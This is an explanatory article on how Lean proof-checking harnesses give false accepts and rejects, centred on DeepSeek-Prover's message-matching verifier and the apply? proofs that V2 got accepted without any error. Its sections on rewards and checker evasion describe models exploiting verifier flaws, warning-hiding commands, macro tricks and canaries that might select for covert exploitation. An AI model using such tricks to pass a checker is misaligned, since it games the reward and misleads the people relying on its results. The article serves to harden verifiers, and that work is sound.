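# Output-parsing errors and shared REPL state in Lean proof-verification harnesses

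## How a program checks a Lean proof and reads the verdict

Lean is a proof assistant. Its users write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and Lean checks that each proof establishes its statement. Language models now write Lean proofs too, often thousands of attempts at a time. Instead of reading every attempt, the groups that train these models or compare them on benchmarks use a harness, a program that submits each one to Lean, reads the output and returns a verdict, score or reward.

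A harness relies on Lean to check a proof, then interprets Lean's output to reach a verdict. That verdict can be wrong in two ways. In a false accept, the harness reports "proved" for something that Lean's core checker has not accepted as a complete proof of the target. In a false reject, it reports "not proved" for a valid proof. Either error can occur even when the core checker works as designed, because the harness may misread the output or the result may be affected by what the same Lean process had already loaded.

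### One theorem, from text to environment

A three-line file in Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4* (Reservoir is Lean's package index) is small enough to follow all the way through. The first two lines, `def f : Nat := 37` and `def g := 2`, give names to two numbers. The last line states a theorem and proves it:

```lean
theorem h : f + g = 39 := by exact rfl
```

Each line is a declaration, which is a named theorem, definition or axiom. In the theorem, `h` is the name and `f + g = 39` is the statement. The tactics, which are instructions for building a proof, come after `by`. The only tactic here tries to prove the statement with `rfl`, the fact that everything equals itself.

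Parsing turns the characters into a syntax tree, and elaboration turns the tree into a fully explicit term in Lean's core logic. During elaboration, Lean works out that `39` is a natural number and that `+` means addition on the natural numbers, and it runs the tactic. According to the Lean Language Reference, tactics build proof terms, and each open goal marks a part of the term that is still missing. There is one goal, `f + g = 39`, before `exact rfl` runs and none afterwards.

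The elaborator is large, and any user can extend it with new tactics and notation, so Lean does not rely on its output being correct. The finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof term is valid. For `h`, the kernel unfolds `f` and `g`, computes 37 + 2 and gets 39 on both sides.

Lean then adds `h` to the environment, the collection of accepted declarations and settings that later code can use. Lean's documentation describes this as a single operation in which the kernel takes an environment and a declaration, checks the declaration, and returns a new environment that contains it. The old environment doesn't change. A declaration that still has holes in it cannot be added.

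Lean runs these stages for each command rather than once per file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean parses, elaborates and checks one top-level declaration, then starts on the next in the updated state. This is why `h` can mention `f` and `g`. An early line can also change how Lean interprets a later one, because a command may add notation or change which names are in scope, not just add theorems.

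The `debug.skipKernelTC` option makes Lean add declarations without the kernel check, and carefully crafted Lean code can bypass the check by manipulating the environment directly. Replay guards against both by sending a compiled file's declarations through the kernel again in a separate run. Kernels also have bugs, which are a separate problem from a harness misreading the output of a sound kernel. Recent release notes in the Lean Language Reference list several tightened kernel checks.

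### What the messages report

As Lean processes a file, it logs messages, each with a position in the source text and a severity. The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* defines three severities: information for output that signals no problem, warning for a potential problem and error for a definite one. If someone tries to prove `f = 2` with `rfl` when `f` is something else, Lean logs an error that begins "type mismatch". The elaborator detects this fault, so no finished proof reaches the kernel. When the kernel does reject a term, Lean normally reports that with an error message too.

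The theorem `h` produces no message, so a harness that relies on messages must infer success from their absence. The kernel's decision is recorded in the environment, which either contains `h` or does not. The elaborator writes the message log separately as it runs.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a build that finishes without errors or warnings means that Lean elaborated the statement and the kernel accepted a proof of it. The chapter also describes limits to the protection such a build gives. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs" among the malicious. That is the right category for a harness to assume even though a language model has no intentions towards Lean, because training that rewards accepted proofs will lead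 the model to whatever gets accepted.

### `sorry`, and what a failed proof leaves behind

Lean users often want to state a theorem now and prove it later, so they write `sorry` in place of the missing proof. `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which Lean's *Axioms* warns can prove anything. The kernel accepts a theorem that claims 1 = 2 with `sorry` as its proof, and the theorem enters the environment like any other. The kernel is correct to accept it, because 1 = 2 does follow from an axiom that proves every statement.

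The kernel can accept an incomplete proof, but Lean provides two ways to detect this. It gives the warning `declaration uses 'sorry'`, and its `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. An axiom check passes a theorem only if this list contains nothing other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses.

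According to Lean's documentation of how it adds declarations, the warning about `sorry` appears only if the option `warn.sorry` is on and the log contains no errors yet. A harness that searches for the warning and ignores errors would therefore miss some incomplete proofs. The Mathlib Manual describes the warning more simply, telling users that Lean warns whenever a proof uses `sorry`.

Lean also attaches the warning only to the declaration that contains the placeholder, not to theorems that rely on it. In *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?* (rzeta0, 2024), a newcomer left a lemma's proof as `sorry` and used the lemma in a second result, and Lean raised no error on the second result. A harness that checked only messages about the final theorem would miss a `sorry` in a lemma it relies on.

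Even an explicit `sorry` can go without a warning because of earlier code in the file. *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled* (Wieser, 2025) gives two theorems that both state `False`, which is never true. Each theorem's proof was `sorry`, which a tactic moved into an auxiliary lemma. With parallel elaboration turned off, Lean warned only about the first theorem. Lean caches auxiliary lemmas by statement, so it apparently reused the first theorem's lemma for the second.

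The text of the warning has also changed. Code that Hanson (2026) posted shows it with backticks around `sorry`, where older versions have straight quotes. A harness that looks for the exact old string could silently stop detecting incomplete proofs after a Lean upgrade.

A proof can also contain placeholders that its author never typed. Lean's main users work in an editor and want to see every mistake in a file, not just the first, so Lean tries to continue after an error. When elaboration of part of a term fails, Lean can catch the exception and put a "synthetic" `sorry` in its place. Similarly, one standard routine in Lean's tactic library tries to close the current goal and, if that fails, logs the error and fills the goal with `sorry`.

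van Doorn (2024), in *have tactic error recovery*, has a small example. The goal is `True`. The proof first introduces a hypothesis `h : True` with a faulty justification, and Lean logs an error at that point. The next tactic looks for a hypothesis that matches the goal, finds `h`, and succeeds. No goal remains open at the end, and the only trace of the fault in the output is the one error.

After recovery of this kind Lean can still add the theorem to the environment under its own name, with sorryAx somewhere inside. It does not always get that far. In van Doorn (2024), in *recover better from deterministic timeout*, the complaint was that a proof which ran out of time left no declaration behind, and the request was that Lean should add the theorem with a placeholder, as it did for other errors. The usual outcomes look like this:

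| What happened | Messages about the theorem | The theorem in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | No error, no `sorry` warning | Present, no sorryAx |
| Author wrote `sorry` | Warning | Present, depends on sorryAx |
| A step failed and Lean recovered | Error | Often present, depends on sorryAx |
| Lean gave up on the declaration | Error | Absent |
| Complete proof that uses an unproved lemma | None | Present, depends on sorryAx |

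Finding the right name in the environment therefore does not settle the matter, and neither does a quiet log.

Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* explains that a synthetic `sorry` placeholder does not trigger the usual warning, because by convention the code that creates it must make sure an error has already been logged. If the code doesn't do this, neither the error nor the warning appears in the log. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced wrong proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a tactic that broke this convention.

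### Talking to Lean through the REPL

A harness can write each proof to a file and run Lean on it, but every run then reloads the imported libraries. Many harnesses instead use the REPL, a long-running Lean process that takes commands and returns answers in JSON, a plain-text data format. In *REPL for Lean 4*, Morrison (2023) announced the first version and called it "primitive".

Here is a request from the manual. It defines a function from the one-element type `Unit` to the natural numbers and leaves the body open:

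```json
{"cmd" : "def f (x : Unit) : Nat := by sorry"}
```

The reply, with the fields in a different order and the end positions left out, is:

```json
{"env": 0,
 "messages":
 [{"severity": "warning",
   "pos": {"line": 1, "column": 4},
   "data": "declaration uses 'sorry'"}],
 "sorries":
 [{"pos": {"line": 1, "column": 29},
   "goal": "x : Unit\n⊢ Nat",
   "proofState": 0}]}
```

The `messages` field holds Lean's log for this command. The warning points to column 4, where the name `f` appears. The `sorries` field lists each placeholder in the submitted text, here at column 29, with the goal it leaves open. The symbol `⊢` separates what is available (`x`) from what must be produced (a natural number). The `env` field is the number that identifies the environment after the command.

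The harness can send such a number back in the `env` field of a later request. According to Reservoir's page, a request with this field runs in that existing environment, and a request without it starts a new one. Only requests without the field may contain imports. A typical harness loads the header (the import and open lines at the top of a file) and then submits many proofs using the number it got back. How well the proofs are isolated from each other depends on how the harness uses these numbers.

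The format is easy to misread in two ways. The manual's sample reply with a type-mismatch error also includes a new environment number, 6, so a new number does not indicate success. The manual's reply for the file that proves `h` has no `messages` field, so a harness has to treat the missing field as an empty list to accept `h`. Without further checks, it will treat any other reply that lacks the field the same way, including one that reports a problem in a field the harness does not read.

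So far the harness has used command mode, submitting a whole declaration at once. The REPL also has a tactic mode, which lets a program build a proof one tactic at a time from a stored proof state. This suits search algorithms that try several next steps and keep the promising ones. In the manual's example, which starts from proof state 0 above, the first tactic applies `Int.natAbs`, a function that turns an integer into a natural number. The reply lists one remaining goal, which is to supply an integer. The next tactic supplies −37, and the reply contains `"goals": []`.

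An empty goal list means that the tactics left no goal open during elaboration, but it does not show that the kernel has accepted the proof. Command mode sends the finished declaration to the kernel, but tactic mode originally did not. Morrison (2025) confirmed this in *request for help on the REPL* in April 2025, when users found false statements getting through, and contributors added a kernel check that month.

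### From verdict to score and reward

On a benchmark, the harness's verdicts become a percentage. The model makes some number of attempts, k, at each theorem, and the theorem counts as solved if the harness accepts at least one of them. The rule treats the two kinds of mistake very differently. Suppose a model has no valid proof of some theorem, but each attempt has a chance p of triggering a false accept. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the theorem ends up in the "solved" column is

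1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 0.3% with 32 attempts and about 56% with 8,192. A flaw too rare to show up in casual use can therefore decide individual results in a large run. False rejects do less harm to this kind of score, because a model that can prove a theorem will usually produce another valid proof among its remaining attempts. In Morrison's thread, Auguste Poiroux, who wrote the REPL's new kernel check, also preferred false negatives to false positives in proof verification.

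False accepts matter more during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, the harness gives each a reward (say 1 for "proved" and 0 for "not proved"), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely. A false accept gets the same reward as a valid proof. This hardly matters on an easy theorem, where valid proofs are rewarded too. But on a theorem the model cannot prove, a false accept may be the only rewarded attempt. The whole adjustment for that theorem then makes the model more likely to repeat that attempt, so p rises above one in ten thousand.

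*A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the Lean community's Zulip chat, argued that models given enough exploration will find a flaw in the proof checker if one exists, without the people running the training being alerted. The post discussed provers including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and AlphaProof, all of which appeared to take their reward directly from the checker. One remedy it proposed was to plant canaries, statements already known to be false, among the training problems, so that an accepted proof of one would expose a fault in the checker. It also raised the concern that discarding models that prove canaries might select for models that exploit the flaw only on other problems.

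Jason Rute, a regular in these discussions, disagreed that bugs would keep coming, and thought that a small, heavily inspected checker and common standards could make them rare. Rute also doubted that canaries would catch everything, since a model may not attempt a blatantly false statement. Rute suggested that the bad step in the DeepSeek case may have looked like legitimate reasoning in the model's trace. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces a false accept that the model stumbles on as strongly as one it gets through a deliberate trick.

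### Two questions for every verdict

A harness should report "proved" only if it has confirmed that the kernel accepted a declaration with the intended name and statement, and that the declaration was checked in a clean environment.

Answering the first question takes more than checking for errors. In Zhu's thread, Kim Morrison pointed out that a short macro could redefine `theorem` so that it does nothing. Lean would then read `theorem false : False := trivial` without an error and add nothing to the environment. Morrison thought any AI pipeline should itself confirm that the declaration is in the environment. Because of `sorry`, the declaration must also be free of `sorryAx` to count as a complete proof.

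A clean environment contains the imports and definitions that the problem calls for, and nothing added by a proof attempt. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which one extra line tells Lean to interpret `+` on natural numbers as multiplication. A theorem that reads `1 + 0 = 0` can then be proved with `rfl`. It passes a build, a replay and an axiom check, and still prints as `1 + 0 = 0`, but the kernel has accepted the true statement that 1 times 0 is 0. Rute's line applies only locally, but a global version would stay in the environment that the REPL returns. If the harness ran the next proof in that environment, `+` would mean multiplication in that proof too.

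## DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's verifier and verdicts by text matching

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a harness with its DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 model in 2024. The harness inferred success from Lean's messages instead of confirming either of these points directly. Later projects reused parts of this code and inherited its weaknesses.

DeepSeek's provers submit a whole proof at once, which takes fewer exchanges with Lean than building it tactic by tactic. Andy Jiang (2025) introduced the successor to V1.5 on the Lean community's Zulip chat in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, and readers soon noticed that two proofs printed in the new model's paper did not work. Jason Rute asked Huajian Xin, who had worked on V1.5, how that version had checked its proofs. Xin linked to `verifier.py` and described the method as very straightforward, "relying on warning messages".

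### How a verdict can come from messages alone

The sketch below is not a copy of DeepSeek's file. It shows the general form of such a rule, using the fields of a REPL reply:

```python
messages = reply.get("messages", [])
errors   = [m for m in messages if m["severity"] == "error"]
warnings = [m for m in messages if m["severity"] == "warning"]
sorries  = reply.get("sorries", [])

passed   = not errors
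complete = (passed and not sorries and
            not any("declaration uses 'sorry'" in m["data"]
                    for m in warnings))
```

The first line takes Lean's messages from the reply, or an empty list if there are none. The next two lines pick out the errors and warnings, and `sorries` holds the placeholders that the REPL found in the submitted text. A proof has `passed` if Lean logged no error. It is `complete` if `sorries` is also empty and no warning contains the expected phrase. A theorem left as `sorry` therefore passes without being complete, so only `complete` should count as "proved".

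Each condition for `complete` requires only that something be absent from Lean's output. The code doesn't check whether the theorem is in the environment or which axioms it uses. The check therefore fails open, meaning that if a fault in Lean or the harness removes evidence of a problem, the verifier accepts the proof. A check that fails closed would require evidence that only a finished proof can produce.

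Leni Aniva, who works on Pantograph, another interface to Lean, made a similar diagnosis in Jiang's thread. Lean has no single message for "this proof is not correct", and Aniva's impression was that DeepSeek's engineers had not covered every way a proof can fail. Aniva wanted tactics to signal failure by throwing exceptions, which a calling program has to handle, rather than by writing strings to a log. Aaron Liu replied that most tactics already do. Even if Liu is right, a harness that relies on the log needs every tactic a model might try to throw an exception when it fails.

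DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) reports using the same testing environment as V1.5. Xin expected the verdict mechanism to be the same too, but still had to check with the current authors. DSP+, a later proving system, reports building on V1.5's scheduler, which spreads proofs over many Lean processes. This alone does not show that DSP+ has the same weakness, because a project can reuse the scheduler and still write its own verdict rule.

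The rule was apparently just as weak in 2024, but the known false accepts all come from V2. Xin had not seen V1.5 use `apply?`, the tactic behind them, and nobody in the thread produced a false accept from V1.5.

### Warnings that are missing or ignored

Missing messages have affected real results. Some of V2's proofs used `apply?` in a way that made Lean 4.9 log neither an error nor the `sorry` warning, and DeepSeek's harness accepted them. Auguste Poiroux ran V2's published solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, through LeanInteract, a Python interface to the REPL, and at first found no issues. Pietro Monticone then pointed out an incomplete proof among them. Poiroux's check had missed it because, like DeepSeek's, it relied on a message that Lean had not logged.

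Members of the team behind Kimina Lean Server, a public service for checking Lean proofs, reported that it caught such proofs. For one of the two in V2's paper, it returned `has_error: False`, `is_valid_with_sorry: True` and `is_valid_no_sorry: False`. These fields make the same distinction as `passed` and `complete` in the sketch. The result is not good evidence that Kimina's rule is sounder, because newer versions of Lean do give the warning for these proofs and the post does not state the server's Lean version.

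Submitted code can also include commands that hide the `sorry` warning. Inoue (2024), in *intentional `sorry`*, wanted to use `sorry` in teaching examples without the distracting warning, and noted that `#guard_msgs (drop warning) in` hides all warnings from the code that follows it. Switching off the `warn.sorry` option hides only the `sorry` warning. The `sorries` list should still show a placeholder that the model typed, but not one that a tactic inserted. The threads contain no example of a model hiding the warning in these ways.

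A rule that looks only for the `sorry` phrase dismisses other warnings as matters of style, even when they suggest that a proof is broken. One of V2's miniF2F solutions, for example, has a broken proof of the claim that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. Under Lean 4.9, Thomas Zhu saw no `sorry` warning for it but did see warnings about tactics that Lean never reached. A newer version of Lean also warned that the proof never used `h₀`, the hypothesis that the product is 1. This was a strong hint that the proof was broken, because the claim is false without that hypothesis (take n = 1 and let the only number be 0).

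Rejecting every proof with a warning would not be a good fix, although the guarantee in the Lean Language Reference does require a build without warnings. When one user, Xu, compiled all of V2's miniF2F solutions, the log was full of warnings about things like unused variables and deprecated theorem names. The proofs were otherwise fine, so the rule would have rejected many valid proofs. It would also have accepted one of the two broken proofs in the paper, for which Zhu found no warnings or errors.

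A tool can be designed to treat the `sorry` warning as harmless. Axiom Math, a company that builds an AI prover, offers a service that compiles Lean code. According to its documentation, the `okay` field of the service's *check* tool stays true even when a declaration uses `sorry` or a disallowed axiom, and anyone who wants a verdict on a proof should use a separate tool, `verify_proof`. A harness that used `okay` as its reward would therefore reward the model for writing `sorry`.

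### When the wording changes

The spelling of a warning can also change, which could break a verifier that matches its text. On 20 January, Broshi (2026), in *Strange module system sorries*, posted a file that supposedly proves the Riemann hypothesis. It has no `sorry` in its source and it compiles, thanks to an oddity in Lean's module system, but Lean marks it with the warning `declaration uses 'sorry'`. On 29 January, Hanson (2026), in *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, posted a theorem whose written proof is just `rfl`. Lean turned that proof into a bare `sorry` and warned `` declaration uses `sorry` ``, with backticks instead of single quotes.

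In both cases the author typed no placeholder, so the REPL's `sorries` list would presumably be empty and the warning would be the only evidence in the reply. The sketch finds the phrase in Broshi's case but not in Hanson's, where backticks have replaced the straight quotes. As a result, `complete` is true for Hanson's proof even though it consists entirely of `sorry`.

The new spelling was part of a wider change to the formatting of Lean's messages. In the thread *Style*, Murrills (2025) observed in October that Lean's core had begun to put backticks around names and code in messages, and asked whether Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, should follow. Kyle Miller recalled that Mathlib had mostly used backticks before core adopted them that year. He added that a name ending in a prime, such as `x'`, looks bad between straight quotes. Others said that the change made messages easier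 to read. Nobody in the thread mentioned programs that search the messages for fixed strings.

The change in the `sorry` warning is hard to tie to one release. Hanson's backticks match Lean's actual message, since the code uses `#guard_msgs` to compare that message with the expected text. The dates of the two posts suggest version 4.27.0, which came out on 24 January, but users often run older versions or release candidates.

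A maintainer could read Lean's release notes for 4.27.0 and 4.28.0 and not learn that the string in the harness was out of date. The 4.27.0 notes (Lean, 2026) highlight ten changes to error messages, none of which concerns `sorry`. The 4.28.0 notes (Lean, 2026), from February, don't mention the new spelling either, although they give a count of 77 "other changes" beyond the features and fixes they list.

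Copying the phrase from documentation is also unsafe, because the spelling varies between sources. Lean's documentation of how it adds declarations, an example in the Lean Language Reference, and sample output from Axiom Math all give the warning with straight quotes. The public leaderboard that Lean's developers keep for AI formalization shows backticks. Lean's page on `sorry` calls it the "this declaration contains sorry" error, which matches neither spelling.

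The false accept described above is inferred from the code, and no harness is known to have broken because of this change. DeepSeek's own harness was safe from it as long as it stayed on Lean 4.9, where the old phrase is correct. However, Lean 4.9 also had the `apply?` fault, which later versions no longer show.

In March 2025 a Lean user posted a shell function that deletes lines containing `declaration uses 'sorry'` from build output, to make the rest easier to read. After an upgrade made that string outdated, the function would stop deleting anything, and its user would notice the clutter at once. A verdict rule that relied on the same string would fail silently. A simple safeguard is to submit a theorem with an incomplete proof whenever the harness starts, and to stop if the harness accepts it. The test proof's `sorry` should come from a tactic or from elaboration. If it were typed in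 the source, it would appear in the `sorries` list, and the harness would reject the proof even if the string match were broken.

### Scoring the text of the proof

Poiroux first planned to address the `apply?` problem by having LeanInteract search for the names of tactics that can leave a `sorry` behind. Eric Wieser doubted that this would reliably show whether a proof is free of `sorry`. Poiroux agreed and proposed that the REPL explicitly check the finished proof. A list of suspicious tactic names, like a list of suspicious messages, misses anything its author did not think of.

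Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions* score a proof from its text. Fireworks, a company that hosts and fine-tunes AI models, based them on the V2 paper, but they are not DeepSeek's own reward. The basic function gives 0.1 to 0.4 to a proof that contains "sorry" or "admitted", with higher scores for using more tactics. A proof without those words starts at 0.5 and can earn up to 0.4 more for the complexity of its tactics. A score of 1.0 requires a match with an expected answer. Another version adds points for subgoals and nested structure.

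None of these criteria needs a Lean process, and the basic installation is a single Python package. The documentation's own example is the clearest sign that Lean plays no part. A sample proof gets 0.85 although it is written in the `begin … end` style of Lean 3, which Lean 4 does not accept. Translating it would not help, because the theorem is false. It states:

∑ i in range n, i = n(n + 1)/2.

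In Lean's library, `range n` runs from 0 to n − 1, so for n = 1 the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The sample's last step wrongly equates (d(d + 1) + 2d)/2 with (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, whose numerators are d² + 3d and d² + 3d + 2. Lean would have rejected that step, but the reward function gives the sample a high score for its tidy induction with named subgoals and no `sorry`.

A score like this might help a model learn what Lean proofs look like, but it can't serve as a verdict. Training on it would reward longer and more elaborate text even if the text proves nothing.

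### Missing fields and cut-off output

The sketch also accepts replies with no `messages` field, which it must do for clean proofs to pass. If the REPL rejected a request, perhaps because the requested environment no longer existed, and returned the error in another field, `complete` would be true for a proof that Lean never checked. This too is inferred from the code, not from a reported case. Requiring an environment number in the reply would at least show that the command had run.

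The effect of truncated output depends on its format. A truncated JSON reply is invalid, so the parser raises an exception before the harness reaches `complete`. If the harness handles the exception by returning "not proved", it fails closed.

Plain text has no such protection, because a truncated log can look complete. For the broken miniF2F proof, Xu ran Lean from the command line on a newer version and got about 800 lines of suggestions from `apply?` before the `sorry` warning appeared. A harness that kept only the first 500 lines would have lost the warning. Zhu suspected for a while that a limit of this kind explained the false accepts, but Poiroux found that the REPL passes on every message. Truncation could therefore hide a warning in this design, but nobody has shown that it has affected a result.

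### Valid proofs that fail for lack of resources

A verifier that returns "not proved" whenever Lean fails to finish keeps out false proofs but also rejects some correct ones. V2's solution to the miniF2F problem `mathd_numbertheory_221` is a well-documented example. The problem is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes from 2 to 31, so the answer is 11. The proof uses `rfl`, which makes Lean compute the count.

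On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the check used all the memory and did not finish. Another user, RexWang, measured about 17.8 GB of memory use and a running time of several minutes. GasStationManager, who proposed the canaries described earlier, ran the solutions overnight through SafeVerify, a tool that replays compiled proofs and compares them with the intended statements. This solution did not finish compiling in that run either. On a rented cloud machine with more memory, it compiled and passed, and it used only the three standard axioms.

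On Xu's laptop, a script ran `#print axioms` on all 439 published solutions. For two of them, the broken `apply?` proof and `mathd_numbertheory_221`, Lean reported "unknown constant", meaning that it had no theorem of that name. Looking for the theorem in the environment is a much better test than looking for warnings, but a harness must also record how the process ended to distinguish a proof that Lean rejected from one that it never finished checking. The result also varied between runs on Xu's laptop, where the log of an overnight build a day earlier lists `mathd_numbertheory_221` as successfully built.

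Lean's own limit does not depend on the machine. Lean counts work in units called heartbeats and by default stops after 200,000 with a deterministic timeout error. The solution file quoted in the thread turns this limit off with `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`. Xu had commented that line out while browsing the files, and a different valid solution then failed to build. This false reject was easy to diagnose because the error message included the name of the limit and instructions for raising it. With the limit off, a heavy proof runs until it reaches the harness's time limit or runs out of memory, and when that happens varies from one machine to the next.

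Changing the Lean version can cause far more proofs to fail than running short of memory. When RexWang moved the solutions from Lean 4.9 to 4.19, 73 of them failed, about one in six. Seven of those needed only a higher recursion limit. Most of the rest failed because theorems they cite had been renamed. This helps explain why a team would stay on an old version even after learning of a fault in it. V2's evaluation also left out benchmark problems that did not work with Lean 4.9.

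One false reject barely changes a score. miniF2F's validation half has 244 problems, so each is worth about 0.4 percentage points. The 222 published solutions for that half include the broken proof and the one for `mathd_numbertheory_221`. A harness on a small laptop that accepted the broken proof and rejected the one for `mathd_numbertheory_221` would report 221 solved problems, the correct total, despite two wrong verdicts.

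## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the proofs that produced no error

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, and readers found the broken `apply?` proofs within about a day. The model came in two sizes, with 7 billion parameters (the 7B) and 671 billion (the 671B). *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao, Song et al., 2025) reported that the 671B solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The other systems in the paper's comparison solved at most eight. The first comments in Jiang's thread were admiring.

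The next day Wang Jingting, who had been running the 7B model locally, wrote that both PutnamBench proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?`, and that the rest of each proof seemed to establish only trivial facts.

People use `apply?` while writing a proof. It searches the library for theorems that might fit the current goal and prints suggestions, and the user replaces `apply?` with one of them. If none of the suggestions finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with `sorry` so that the rest of the proof can still run. A proof that still contains `apply?` is therefore usually unfinished, although the tactic occasionally finds a theorem that closes the goal completely.

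### The three proofs

The first printed proof is for problem A4 of the 2005 competition. Every entry of an n × n matrix is 1 or −1, and its rows are mutually orthogonal. The matrix has an a × b submatrix of ones, and the task is to show that ab ≤ n. After some preliminaries, the model's proof consists of this chain, with the tactics shown here as comments:

```lean
calc a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b)   -- simp
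     _     ≤ Cardinal.toNat n         -- apply?
     _     = n                        -- simp
```

A cardinal number measures the size of a collection, and `Cardinal.toNat` turns a finite cardinal into a natural number. Here a, b and n are already natural numbers, so the first and last lines only change the notation. The middle line is the original claim, and `apply?` is its whole proof. The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, and without that fact the claim is false. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of ones is its own 2 × 2 submatrix of ones, so ab is 4 but n is only 2.

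Jason Rute noticed that most of the assumptions went unused and asked whether PutnamBench had misstated the problem or DeepSeek's harness had a bug. Rute worried that if the harness had a bug, DeepSeek's numbers might be much too high.

The other printed proof is for problem B4 of 2007, which is to count the pairs of real polynomials P and Q with P² + Q² = X²ⁿ + 1 and deg P > deg Q. The answer is 2ⁿ⁺¹. The model's proof repeatedly states this answer as an intermediate claim, rewrites the innermost copy in terms of cardinals, and calls `apply?`.

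Rute then suggested searching DeepSeek's released miniF2F solutions for the same tactic. Pietro Monticone found one in the validation half. It is the broken proof, described earlier, that n non-negative numbers with product 1 have a sum of at least n. The proof tries to get there through the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and it uses `apply?` for that inequality:

(x₁ + … + xₘ)/m ≥ (x₁ · … · xₘ)^(1/m).

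The model also wrote the inequality incorrectly. In the Lean text, the exponent `1 / m` is a division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so it equals 0 whenever m is at least 2. The right side is then 1, and the inequality would require any two non-negative numbers to average at least 1. This is false when both numbers are 0, so no theorem in the library could have closed the goal.

When Deming Xu searched the text of all the released miniF2F solutions, this was the only file that contained `apply?`.

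### The theory that suggestions crowded out the warning

An unsuccessful `apply?` normally produces the warning `declaration uses 'sorry'`. DeepSeek's harness checked for that warning, so readers had to explain why the harness hadn't detected it.

Thomas Zhu, who proposed the first theory, suspected that DeepSeek's REPL limited the number of messages it reported. VS Code, the editor most Lean users use, has a similar limit and underlines at most 500 messages in a file. The `apply?` in the miniF2F proof produces hundreds of suggestions, each of which counts as a message, so the editor never underlines the `sorry` warning. A harness with such a limit would catch `apply?` on a short false statement that attracts few suggestions but miss it on a long one. Newer versions of Lean also gave the miniF2F proof an odd error about "level params", and Zhu thought the suggestions might have crowded this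 out too. Auguste Poiroux wondered whether the model had learned to call `apply?` to hide earlier errors.

Poiroux at first reported that tests supported the theory. Zhu could not reproduce the effect and asked for an example, so Poiroux checked the REPL's output. The REPL returned every message. For the miniF2F proof, those messages included the `sorry` warning under Lean 4.18.0 but not under Lean 4.9.0. Poiroux was using almost the same REPL code with both versions, so the difference had to come from Lean itself. Zhu then put DeepSeek's solutions into a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project and found no `sorry` warning in Lean's output either.

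The small example that Zhu posted about two hours later rules out the theory. In it, `apply?` makes only 23 suggestions, below any limit of 500, and the warning is still missing.

### How the error and the warning both disappeared

Zhu's example used a piece of notation from Mathlib. Kim Morrison, replying in Zhu's thread, cut it down to one that needs no library at all:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
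  have := Type _
  apply?
```

In Lean 4.9.0, this apparent proof of `False` produces suggestions but no errors or warnings. On the next line, Morrison tried to use `f` to prove `False` again, but Lean reported that `f` was unknown.

The line `have := Type _` matters because of its universe level, even though nothing later refers to it. A type of all types would lead to a contradiction, so Lean arranges types in levels. The natural numbers belong to `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. The underscore leaves Lean to infer the level from context, but the context here doesn't determine it, so Lean turns the unknown level into a parameter named `u_1`. A theorem may have such parameters only if they appear in its statement or the author declares them. The statement `False` contains no level, so Lean should reject the theorem with an error about an "invalid occurrence of universe level".

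Zhu worked through the source code of Lean 4.9.0 to find out what happened to that error:

1. `apply?` finds nothing that closes the goal and calls a function named `admitGoal`. This fills the goal with a synthetic `sorry`, the kind of placeholder that should only follow a logged error. `apply?` has not logged one.
2. No goal remains open, so Lean goes on to the checks that follow the tactics. One of them looks for hidden universe levels, finds `u_1`, and raises an error.
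3. The error message includes the proof term, which contains the synthetic `sorry`. Lean suppresses such messages, on the assumption that they are only consequences of an error the user has already seen.
4. The error still stops elaboration, even though nobody sees it. Lean does not reach the step that sends the declaration to the kernel and adds it to the environment.
5. That step would also have given the `sorry` warning, so the warning doesn't appear either.

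Zhu tested this account by removing `apply?` and inserting the placeholder directly, as `sorryAx False (synthetic := true)`. Lean 4.9.0 again reported no error. When Zhu changed `true` to `false`, so that Lean treated the placeholder as one the author had typed, the universe error appeared.

Neither ingredient is enough alone. Monticone confirmed that `apply?` by itself, on the goal `False`, does give the `sorry` warning in Lean 4.9.0. The combinations come out as follows:

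| Proof of `False` in Lean 4.9.0 | What Lean reports | Does the proof reach the kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| `apply?` alone | `sorry` warning | Yes |
| `Type _` and an ordinary `sorry` | Universe error | No |
| `Type _` and `apply?` | Suggestions only | No |

In the two PutnamBench proofs, the stray universe level came from `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma about cardinals instead of `Type _`. Mathlib has a separate type of cardinals for each universe. To elaborate `Cardinal.toNat (a * b)`, Lean must treat `a * b` as a cardinal in some universe, and nothing in the problem determines which one. Aaron Liu explained that the undetermined level becomes a parameter when Lean finishes elaborating the declaration, as in the small example. The miniF2F proof introduced its stray level with `Type*`, the Mathlib notation in Zhu's original example.

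This also explains why the proof of the 2005 problem did not compile even when Monticone replaced `apply?` with `sorry`, a result that had puzzled readers because it made the proof's acceptance seem even stranger. With an ordinary `sorry`, Lean still reports the universe error. RexWang, who built another small example around `Cardinal.toNat`, observed the same thing.

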